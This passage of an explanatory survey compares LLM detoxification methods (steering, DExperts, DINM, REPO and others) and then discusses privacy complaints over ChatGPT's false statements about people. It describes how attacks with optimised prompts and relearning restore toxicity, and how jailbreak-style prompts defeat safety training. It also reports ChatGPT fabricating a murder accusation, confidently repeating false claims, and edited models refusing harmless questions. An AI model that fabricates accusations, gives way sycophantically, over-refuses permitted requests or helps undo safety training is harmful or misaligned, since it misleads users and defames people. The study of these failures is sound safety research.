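With $\lambda=0.5$, a version with toxicity 0.3 and similarity 0.95 scores 0.825, while one with toxicity 0.1 and similarity 0.7 scores 0.80. The method can therefore keep some toxicity to preserve meaning.

When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on texts rewritten with a prompt alone, its toxicity probability fell just slightly, from 54% to 48%. It fell to 26% when the rewriting process also lowered the scores of toxic words. They present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning existing models that had already learned from unfiltered text. The results therefore don't show how a model trained only on rewritten text would behave.

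### Whether some toxic data helps

Li and colleagues argue that removing toxic data can make a model's toxicity harder to control later. A model has to represent more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for something useful, pushing the model away from toxicity damages the useful feature too. They measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

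$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features with few training examples were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples.

To test the idea on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about 1 billion weights. Every version learned from the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The researchers added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice. Linear classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more easily in the hidden states of the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in those of the model trained without it.

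The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% toxic data, which responded best to steering (a method that shifts hidden states while the model runs). Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
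| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with toxic data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model. The DPO result is the most convincing, because the treated model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's, at almost the same loss.

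With strong steering, the model with toxic data had low toxicity but a much higher loss, which makes the result less impressive. It is fairer to compare this model under medium steering (loss 2.85) with the clean model under strong steering (loss 2.88). In that comparison, the model with toxic data has a lower toxicity score on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but not on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3).

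Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded in 46% of cases on the clean model and 38.5% on the other model. With 200 prompts, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

They describe their results as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, which goes too far for a study of one small model and one source of toxic data. Steering also became less effective when they added more than 10% toxic data, and they say developers would have to find the right share by experiment. The method would be a poor choice for a developer who publishes the weights of an untreated model, because anyone who downloads it gets the more toxic version.

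### Adjusting the choice of words

DExperts combines the main model's predictions with those of an expert and an anti-expert, which can be smaller models. Liu and colleagues trained the expert on comments that no human rater had called toxic, and the anti-expert on comments that at least half of the raters had. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

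$$\tilde P=\text{softmax}\big(z+\alpha(z^+-z^-)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Equivalently, the method multiplies each word's original probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the main model is choosing between an insult and a neutral word and gives both a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. The expert gives them 0 and 2, and the anti-expert gives them 3 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, the insult's new logit is $2+(0-3)=-1$ and the neutral word's is $2+(2-1)=3$. The neutral word is now $e^4\approx 55$ times as probable as the insult, whose probability has fallen to about 2%.

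Because both small models learned from the same kind of comments, the subtraction largely cancels out what they have in common, such as grammar and the usual subjects of online comments, and leaves mainly the difference in tone. DExperts also chooses only from words that were already reasonably likely under the main model, which stops the small models from introducing odd ones.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts and $\alpha=2$. PPLM adjusts the hidden states at each step using the gradient of a toxicity classifier. GeDi uses a smaller model to estimate how likely each possible next word is to make the text toxic. They used a larger model to calculate the perplexity of the output, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

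| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Expert on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

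The expert alone was still quite toxic, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the anti-expert. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train an anti-expert that made DExperts roughly as effective as GeDi. Because DExperts needs a model's word probabilities but not its weights, it also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through an online service.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. This is consistent with the table, since the raters compared randomly chosen continuations, while the automatic measures are based on the worst of 25.

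### Steering the hidden states

Steering starts from pairs of toxic and harmless texts. A researcher runs the model on both, records the hidden states, and subtracts the average toxic state from the average harmless one. The result is a vector $v$ that points away from toxicity. Each time the model runs, a program adds a multiple of it:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\sigma\,v .$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ adjusts it to how much the states normally vary along $v$.

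Suppose the states of toxic texts average $(3,\,1)$ and those of harmless texts average $(1,\,3)$, so $v=(-2,\,2)$. Adding half of $v$ moves a toxic state from $(3,\,1)$ to $(2,\,2)$, halfway to the harmless average. But it also moves a harmless state, which needed no correction, from $(1,\,3)$ to $(0,\,4)$. Strong steering can therefore push ordinary text into states that the model never encountered in training, which makes the text worse.

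Steering fewer parts of the model can limit this damage. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work independently. Inference-time intervention (ITI), the steering method that Li and colleagues used, picks the heads from which a linear classifier can best predict toxicity. But a head chosen this way may detect toxic text without helping to produce it.

*CausalDetox* tries to find the heads that cause toxic output. Wang and colleagues rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency. If $Z$ is 1 when a head carries a certain signal, and $Y$ is 1 when the text is toxic, this is

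$$\text{PNS}=P\big(Y(Z{=}1)=1\ \text{and}\ Y(Z{=}0)=0\big),$$

the probability that the text would be toxic with the signal and harmless without it. A head that reacts to angry subjects but doesn't affect the wording should score low, however well it predicts toxicity.

The researchers rank the heads by a lower bound on this probability, which they estimate from recorded activations rather than by switching heads on and off. One model predicts the toxicity label, and another tries to account for what the heads have in common, such as the topic. The ranking is causal only if the second model captures everything relevant, which the recordings alone can't confirm. The researchers also ran a test that masks heads, but they used it only as supporting evidence.

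CausalDetox produced lower toxicity scores than ITI in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The largest gap was for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with harmless rewrites, where the untreated model scored 0.456, ITI 0.435 and CausalDetox 0.381. Two people also rated 60 texts from LLaMA-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the untreated model, 0.203 for ITI and 0.184 for CausalDetox. The difference between the two steering methods, about two texts in a hundred, is too small for a sample of this size to confirm.

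Toxicity scores mean little on their own. At the strongest settings (72 heads and $\alpha=10$), toxicity for LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox fell from 0.475 to 0.011, but fluency, as rated by another language model on a three-point scale, also fell from 1.47 to 0.45.

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing a separate steering vector for each input, based on similar texts. This reduced toxicity on ToxiGen further, from 0.183 to 0.173, but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. Fine-tuning the selected heads instead of steering them lowered toxicity only from 0.250 to 0.220.

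Just before the model chooses a word, Tian and colleagues mix its final hidden state with that of a three-layer model trained on safe text. On four 7-billion-parameter models, toxicity fell from about 40 by 0.01 to 3.3 points. They point to individual outputs that improved a lot, but these small average changes are weak evidence that the method works in general.

### Subtracting a toxic task vector

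A developer can apply a similar subtraction to the weights. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on toxic text changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$. The difference $\tau=\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta$ is a task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original model:

$$\theta'=\theta-\lambda\tau .$$

If training on toxic text raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, subtracting that 0.12 increase from the original weight with $\lambda=1$ gives 0.38. Unlike DExperts, this method needs no extra models when generating text.

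Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model about grammar and the subjects of those comments, so subtracting the whole change removes some of this knowledge too. Ext-Sub, a method from 2023, tries to separate the toxic part of the change from the general ability and subtracts only the toxic part. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included the method in a test of whether models resist harmful requests. Ext-Sub raised the average share of safe answers from 43.5% to 58.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 47.3% to 53.1% on Mistral-7B.

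### What preference training leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues examined how preference training with DPO lowers the toxicity of GPT-2. They trained a linear classifier to find a direction for toxicity and looked for value vectors in the MLP layers that point the same way. These vectors add toxic content to the hidden state when their keys match the input. DPO left the vectors in place and reduced toxicity by shifting the hidden states so that they matched those keys less often.

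In the lookup formula for MLP layers, negative match scores count as zero. Suppose an input matches the key of a toxic value $v_i$ with a score of 2 before DPO and −0.5 afterwards. The layer adds $2v_i$ before DPO and nothing afterwards. But if an unusual prompt or a little further training raises the score by 1, to 0.5, the layer adds $0.5v_i$ again. Li and colleagues report that Lee's group could undo DPO's protection with a simple linear shift of the hidden states.

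Later researchers responded to this finding in opposite ways. Li and colleagues reasoned that if later training can't remove the toxic mechanism, it may be better to let the model learn a clear representation of toxicity, which is easier to control. Other researchers have tried to remove the mechanism.

### DINM: editing a toxic layer

DINM uses knowledge editing to make a model refuse harmful requests. It was developed with SafeEdit, a benchmark of 540 harmful questions in nine categories combined with 48 attack prompts, such as one promising a tip for a good answer. "Toxic" has a broader meaning in SafeEdit than in Perspective. One SafeEdit question is where to sell stolen art, and a polite, helpful answer counts as a failure.

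The method needs one attack prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues run the model on both answers and choose the layer where the hidden states differ most:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}}=\arg\max_\ell\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}}-h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert .$$

They then train only the second MLP matrix of this layer for a few steps to make the safe answer more probable. A penalty keeps the model's answer to an ordinary question close to the original. They also add a one-sentence instruction to the end of every request to answer if the request is reasonable.

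DINM raised the average share of safe answers on new combinations of questions and attacks from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. Part of this increase came from the added sentence. The next table gives a slightly different average, which also includes the request used for the edit.

| Version | Safe answers, Llama (%) | Safe answers, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|
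| Unchanged model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Added sentence only | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Edit only | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Sentence, with an edit to a random layer | 80.3 | 67.9 |
| DINM (sentence and edit) | 88.6 | 96.6 |

The sentence alone produced about half of DINM's improvement on both models. On Mistral, editing a random layer was worse than not editing, so the choice of layer mattered. When editing single facts, by contrast, causal tracing results are only weakly related to whether an edit succeeds.

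Wang and colleagues compared DINM with fine-tuning and DPO on a separate test set. They used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to measure any loss of ability.

| Method | Safe answers, Llama (%) | TriviaQA, Llama (%) | Safe answers, Mistral (%) | TriviaQA, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 65.9 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.6 | 87.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 50.1 | 93.7 | 6.1 |
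| DINM | 92.2 | 51.6 | 97.1 | 42.9 |

On Llama, DINM was the safest and lost 3.6 points on TriviaQA. On Mistral it lost 8.4 points, partly because the edited model had learned to refuse too readily. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, such models usually responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions or biases. DINM also made models repeat sentences. Fine-tuning and DPO damaged Mistral far more, but scores of 10% and 6% suggest that the training went badly wrong, so they are weak evidence of how well-tuned versions would perform.

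Wang and colleagues also applied Lee and colleagues' analysis to Mistral. Fine-tuning and DPO hardly changed the toxicity of the matrix that DINM edits and instead shifted its inputs, as DPO had done in GPT-2. DINM left the inputs unchanged and lowered the matrix's toxicity by 2.72%. They take this as a sign that DINM begins to erase toxicity, while the other methods bypass it. The unchanged inputs don't support this interpretation, because DINM trains only that matrix and can't affect what enters it. A 2.72% reduction is also small for erasure, and Wang and colleagues call their explanation hypothetical.

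### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Representation erasure makes a stronger claim. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues train a language model together with a small classifier, which tries to tell from the hidden state of each token whether it comes from a toxic or a harmless continuation. The language model learns to make this impossible. In their method, REPO, the language model minimises

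$$\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The first term keeps the language model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. The second term is subtracted, which rewards the language model when the classifier makes mistakes. Without the first term, the language model could defeat the classifier by making all its hidden states the same, which would leave it unable to predict text properly.

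REPO applies the classifier to each token separately. When the researchers averaged the hidden states over short stretches of text instead, the changes spread to harmless words and the results got worse. REPO also changed the neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction much more than DPO did, as an erasure method should if Lee and colleagues' account is right.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to restore the toxicity in three ways. They fine-tuned each model on ten toxic examples (relearning), searched for prompts that move its hidden states closer to those of the original model, and removed the average difference between the two models' hidden states. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for GPT-2 Medium, which scored 0.513 before detoxification.

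| Method | After detoxification | After relearning | With optimised prompts | With the difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.347 | 0.335 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.389 | 0.525 |

REPO and DPO differed most clearly under the optimised prompts, which had almost no effect on REPO but made the DPO model more toxic than the original. This supports the view that DPO leaves a working toxic mechanism behind. Relearning reversed 29% of REPO's improvement and 46% of DPO's. When the researchers removed the difference in hidden states, both methods lost about a third of their improvement.

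On the newer Gemma 2B, REPO was again the most robust, but DPO was also fairly robust. Relearning raised toxicity from 0.215 to 0.257 for REPO and from 0.244 to 0.304 for DPO. Optimised prompts raised DPO's toxicity only to 0.269. DPO's severe failure on GPT-2 Medium may therefore not occur in other models.

REPO had little effect on the models' other abilities. Gemma 2B answered 41.8% of MMLU questions correctly before REPO and 42.2% after, and its score also stayed within one percentage point of the original with the other methods compared. GPT-2 Small's perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed.

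Toxicity is harder to recover after REPO, but these results don't show that it is gone, since ten examples still brought some of it back. The classifier has only one hidden layer of 16 units, and a larger one trained afterwards might find differences that it missed. Classifier size affected the results, since a simpler linear classifier left toxicity on GPT-2 Small at 0.240, compared with 0.191 for the one with a hidden layer.

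REPO and the 2025 work on toxic data have opposite goals for how a model represents toxicity. Steering works best when toxicity has a clear direction of its own, and REPO tries to erase that direction. Steering suits a model that stays on a company's own servers, while erasure makes more sense for published weights, although an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model on many more than ten examples.

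### Different methods on the same test

In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) compared methods that act on a model's output words with methods that act on its hidden states. RAD adjusts word scores with a trained reward model, while Toxification Reversal and DeStein steer the hidden states. They tested the methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 prompts that are especially likely to lead to toxic text. For each prompt, they sampled three continuations at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model nearly always choose its most probable word.

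| Method | Acts on | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.639 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | Output words | 0.562 | 4.2 |
| Toxification Reversal | Hidden states | 0.321 | 6.6 |
| GeDi | Output words | 0.250 | 7.5 |
| RAD, weakest setting shown | Output words | 0.120 | 5.5 |
| DeStein | Hidden states | 0.062 | 8.7 |
| TIDE | Input vectors | 0.003 | 5.5 |

TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, makes small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt, scores the resulting continuations with the Perspective classifier, and moves the vectors in the direction that lowers toxicity. It stops when the score falls below 0.5, which is also the threshold for counting a text as toxic. Because Perspective is also used to evaluate the final text, this design nearly guarantees a toxicity probability near zero. Saglam and Kalogerias report that TIDE still did better at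 similar perplexity when they evaluated it with a different classifier, Detoxify. TIDE took up to about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

DExperts did much worse here than in its original test, where it cut toxicity probability by three quarters. One possible reason is the low temperature. DExperts can sample only words to which the main model assigns high probability, and a low temperature may leave few alternatives. The harder prompts probably also contributed.

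Shao and colleagues add rewritten training data to the comparison, testing with 25 continuations of each ToxiGen prompt. LM-Steer steers a model through its word vectors, and UniDetox fine-tunes the model on a small artificial dataset. Variety is the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Model | Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety | MMLU (%) |
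|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | None | 0.54 | 17.5 | 0.46 | 31.8 |
| | DExperts | 0.48 | 18.1 | 0.46 | 30.8 |
| | LM-Steer | 0.42 | 19.4 | 0.45 | 29.7 |
| | UniDetox | 0.42 | 11.3 | 0.37 | 31.6 |
| | Rewritten data | 0.18 | 21.5 | 0.22 | 30.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 0.59 | 7.5 | 0.44 | 40.9 |
| | LM-Steer | 0.46 | 11.6 | 0.38 | 41.0 |
| | DExperts | 0.45 | 10.6 | 0.42 | 37.8 |
| | UniDetox | 0.28 | 7.0 | 0.27 | 38.7 |
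| | Rewritten data | 0.16 | 18.4 | 0.21 | 38.6 |

Rewritten data gave the lowest toxicity on both models and lowered MMLU scores by only one to two points. But the variety of the text fell by about half, and LLaMA2-7B's perplexity more than doubled. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their models may give more cautious, template-like answers. A model that repeats a few safe phrases is less likely to produce something toxic in 25 attempts, so part of the drop in toxicity may come from repetition.

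Perplexity does not always reveal this problem, as the results for UniDetox show. For both models, text generated after UniDetox had lower perplexity than text from the untreated version, which would normally suggest better writing, but it was also less varied. Predictable text has low perplexity whether or not it is good, so a developer choosing between these methods would also need people to read the output.

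## Whether these changes make a model conform to norms

Researchers often present these methods as ways to make a model behave as it should. Liu and colleagues, in their tutorial on knowledge control, describe interventions of this kind as a practical way to improve safety, privacy and fairness. The argument that such interventions align a model with factual and social norms needs four premises:

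1. A violation comes from a specifiable item of knowledge or habit.
2. A developer can change that item without disturbing the rest of the model.
3. The change holds in new situations.
4. Someone is entitled to say what the right content is.

Experiments show that neither of the two premises in the middle holds reliably. Long sequences of edits often change a model's answers to unrelated questions, and edits that pass the usual test often fail in ordinary question answering. After unlearning, retraining a model on some of the removed facts can bring back most of the others. Even a method that worked perfectly would need an item to change and someone to choose the new content.

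### Whether there is an item to change

The argument applies well to an outdated answer about who is president, because there is one fact and one correction. It also applies to a private address that the model has memorised, but not to many other violations.

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for court decisions, and the model gives a plausible case name, year and page number for a decision that no court made. No training document contained this citation, so there is nothing to put in a forget set. Knowledge editing could change the answer to this question, but the model might invent another case for the next. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations, meaning new and false statements by an AI system, result from how these models generate text and do not reproduce errors in the training data.

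Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training data, and those fit the premise better. Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the training sources included social media and discussion forums, which can contain false statements about other people. A user who receives a false answer usually can't tell whether the model copied it or made it up.

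One reply is that developers should change the model's habit of inventing sources, not any single citation. They can train against this habit, for example by using DPO to teach the model to admit ignorance rather than invent a case. But the habit is hard to isolate, because the model also needs the ability to fill gaps with likely text when it answers questions it has never seen before. Too much training against this ability would make the model refuse questions it could have answered.

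General training and web search seem to make models invent fewer facts. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that GPT-5-Thinking, a model from 2025, had a hallucination rate of 3.7% when writing short biographies without web search and 1.0% with it. On PersonQA, an earlier test of facts about people, OpenAI's models answered between 15.5% and 70% of questions correctly without web access. The two tests use different measures and did not include the same models, so they don't show how much progress OpenAI made. The biographies were about notable people, and a model may do much worse on someone few web pages mention.

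A false inference from true facts is a harder case for the premise. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a doctor worked at a clinic until 2020 and that the authorities closed the clinic for fraud that year. It then tells a patient that the doctor committed fraud. Removing either fact would make the model less accurate. An editor could add the statement that this doctor took no part in the fraud, but the model could still accuse the clinic's thirty other employees. The fault is in the inference from the clinic's record to the doctor's conduct, and a model should still be able to make that kind of inference when the evidence supports it.

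The premise fails most clearly for advice that is harmful only in context. Recommending ibuprofen for a headache is usually sound advice, but it can be dangerous for a user who mentioned kidney disease earlier in the conversation. A model that makes this mistake still needs its knowledge of ibuprofen, and it may also have learned about the risk to the kidneys. It failed to apply what it had learned, so neither unlearning nor editing its answer to the headache question would help. Detoxification would not help either, because the reply is polite.

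#### Knowing the truth and stating it

The factual norm applies to a model's statements, and a model can have the right information without stating it. Suppose a model correctly answers that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, but agrees with a user who insists that it is. Editing the fact would not help, because the model already answers correctly when simply asked. The developer would have to make the model less likely to give way to users, but it might then also repeat its own errors when users question them. When the Canadian testers asked ChatGPT to confirm its false claim that an academic had worked on a research project, it confidently repeated the claim.

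A model can also state a fact that is not stored in its weights if a program adds a current web page to its prompt. This satisfies the factual norm for the reader, but it may not satisfy the person the statement is about, who may object to what the model would say without the page. Two complaints against OpenAI depend on this difference.

### The noyb complaints

In April 2024, noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was this person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), he had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date, and that it could block data on prompts containing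 his name only by blocking all information about him. The complaint asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, make OpenAI disclose the data it held about Schrems, and fine the company.

The second complaint, which noyb (2025) sent to Norway's authority in March 2025, concerned a far more damaging falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. None of this had happened, but the reply included his real home town and the right number of sons. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, it sent him a standard reply. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested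 a fine.

Both complaints rely on the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. Schrems's date of birth has one right answer, so knowledge editing is a natural way to correct it. The murder story is harder to correct because there is no true version to replace it with. For a private person, the best answer to "Who is he?" may be that the model has no reliable information, which would mean editing the model to refuse.

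Unlearning is hard to apply to the murder story for a different reason, because it requires a forget set of documents and there were probably none about a crime that never happened. The story's correct details might have come from web pages about Holmen, or the model might have guessed them. Even if OpenAI removed every page about him and retrained, the new model might still invent a story when a user typed his name.

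#### Blocking and correcting

Blocking prevents a statement from reaching the user, while correcting replaces it with a true one. A user who asked for Schrems's date of birth would receive no date after a block and the right date after a correction. A block can also cover too much, as when it hides everything about a public figure, or too little. A filter that looks for Holmen's name would miss a reply that told the story about an unnamed father of three from his town.

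OpenAI later let ChatGPT search the web for people, and it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement on the second complaint, noyb welcomes this result but argues that the false data may remain in the model and that the GDPR covers a company's internal data as well as what it shows to users. It adds that OpenAI trains on users' conversations by default, so the false reply could itself become training data.

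It is less clear what remains inside the model. If ChatGPT gave the same wrong date of birth every time, its weights probably linked Schrems to that date. If it gave a different date each time, the dates were probably guesses, with no stored date to erase. The murder story may likewise have existed only as a likely continuation of a particular prompt. A model that readily produces a false accusation can harm someone whether or not the accusation is stored anywhere, so this doesn't settle the complaint in OpenAI's favour. But an order to delete the false data might have no definite target, while an order to prevent the false statement would have one.

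Jansen asks whether every false statement a model makes about an identifiable person legally counts as personal data in the first place. The answer may depend on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The murder story looked like a factual biography, so the case for treating it as personal data is stronger than it would be for obvious fiction.

Neither complaint has led to a decision, so the regulators have not yet settled whether blocking is enough. According to noyb's log of the Schrems case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and concluded that September that it did not have sole jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. OpenAI had replied to the request for Schrems's data in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The Irish commission had also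 become the lead authority in the Holmen case by June 2025, according to noyb. That case was still pending in autumn 2026, as was the Schrems case, according to noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*.

### What OpenAI says it does

The Canadian investigation gives a more recent account of what OpenAI says it can change. The regulators studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, but also considered measures the company introduced later.

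| Approach | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | A tool masks names, phone numbers and other personal information in web data, licensed data and users' conversations before training |
| Training after pretraining | OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, even if it was public on the web |
| Retrieval | After a correction request, OpenAI can prompt the model to search the web when users ask about that person |
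| Output filters | A blocklist keeps a person's verified information out of replies, and a newer tool blocks single details about public figures |
| Unlearning | OpenAI said that making a trained model stop using specific personal information is not currently feasible |
| Knowledge editing | The measures listed in the overview include no edit to a single fact in the weights |

OpenAI assesses each correction request separately and uses the blocklist if technical obstacles prevent a correction. The overview does not specify what a correction other than blocking or web search would involve, so it does not rule out some form of editing. These are also one company's statements about its own products, and other developers may handle corrections differently.

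The tool that blocks single details addresses part of the first noyb complaint. In 2024, OpenAI said it could hide Schrems's date of birth only by hiding everything about him. The company now says it can block one detail about a public figure and keep the rest available. Because the tool only blocks details, a user who asks for the date will still not get the right one.

OpenAI acts on a request only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person who made it, so someone with a common name may be unable to get a false statement blocked. The regulators considered this a gap, though without the rule, a block requested by one person would also affect everyone else with the same name.

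Web search can make a model's answers more accurate but less protective of privacy. The regulators asked the same questions of GPT-4 with web search and GPT-3.5 without it, and GPT-4 disclosed more personal information. The two models differ in other ways, so search may not explain the whole difference. The regulators still welcomed search because it shows users the sources of an answer, but they noted that ChatGPT does not always use it. OpenAI also promised to test a rule that would put a social norm above complete and accurate answers. Its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives, even when a current web page states them.

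### Who decides what is right

A developer can check a date of birth against records, but other requested edits concern questions that records can't settle. To make those edits, the developer has to choose an answer.

India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir. If a user asks which country the city of Srinagar is in, an edited model could answer "India", which administers the city, or describe the dispute. Describing the dispute is the more complete answer and violates no factual norm, but a government that wants the model to endorse its claim might still object. Calling the edit it wants a factual correction would hide a political choice. Editing the weights would also impose that choice on users everywhere, whereas an instruction in the prompt can vary by country.

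People can also disagree about whether a model should forget true information. Suppose a newspaper correctly reported fifteen years ago that a court had found a surgeon negligent. The surgeon has practised safely since then and wants the model to forget the report, while a patient choosing a surgeon wants to know about it. Under the factual norm, the model should keep the report, provided it also gives the date. Both people can appeal to the social norm, since communities value second chances as well as warnings about risk. Better unlearning methods could not settle who should prevail.

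Training a model to avoid an offensive word can raise a similar problem. Many Inuit in Canada find "Eskimo" insulting, but some Alaska Natives still use it for themselves. A developer who trained a model to replace it with "Inuit" everywhere would respect the first group's wishes but cause the model to misdescribe the Yupik people of Alaska, who are not Inuit.

#### Developers, law and communities

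Developers have a practical claim to decide. They can act within days, test the effects of a change, and see failures across many users. They also can't avoid choosing, since selecting training data already favours some content. But a developer has a commercial interest in releasing its product and in keeping the cost of complaints low. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI released ChatGPT without establishing how accurate its statements about people were. They quote an OpenAI co-founder as saying that factual accuracy had been the company's biggest concern before the release. OpenAI disagreed with most of the regulators' findings.

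Courts and regulators answer to the public, give reasons and allow appeals. They can also compel a company to act when one person's complaint would not. Their main weaknesses are delay and disagreement. Schrems's complaint had been pending for more than two years by autumn 2026. The Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI on March 18, 2026, more than a year after the regulator had imposed it, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

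The four Canadian offices examined the same facts but reached different conclusions because they apply different laws. The federal office found that OpenAI's new measures conditionally resolved the complaint. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for data collected from the web. Quebec accepted some of the measures but considered the questions of consent and data retention unresolved. The offices also disagreed about accuracy. Quebec's law requires personal information to be accurate when an organisation uses it to make a decision about someone, and its regulator found no evidence that ChatGPT had done so. The federal office and Alberta found a violation without requiring evidence of such a decision. A developer with one model for all of Canada would have to follow the strictest rule or adapt its service to each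 province.

The case for community authority is that the people a word describes usually know best what it implies and suffer most from its misuse. An American developer and a court in Dublin may both misjudge a word from northern Canada. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a community, since its members often disagree, and an organisation that claims to represent them may mainly represent its leaders. Communities can also make requests that go beyond respectful language, and their authority would not cover these. For example, it would not entitle a religious group to have a model stop reporting proven abuse by its clergy.

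Who or what should decide therefore depends on the request. Evidence should settle factual questions, whoever asks for the correction. Courts and regulators are better placed to weigh one person's privacy against the public's interest, because both sides can present their case and appeal. Communities should have the most influence over how a model refers to them. Developers have to carry out these decisions but have a weaker claim to make them alone. Where communities legitimately differ, instructions or retrieved text are usually better than changing the weights, because a developer can adapt them to the setting and withdraw them easily.

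### Planting falsehoods and bias

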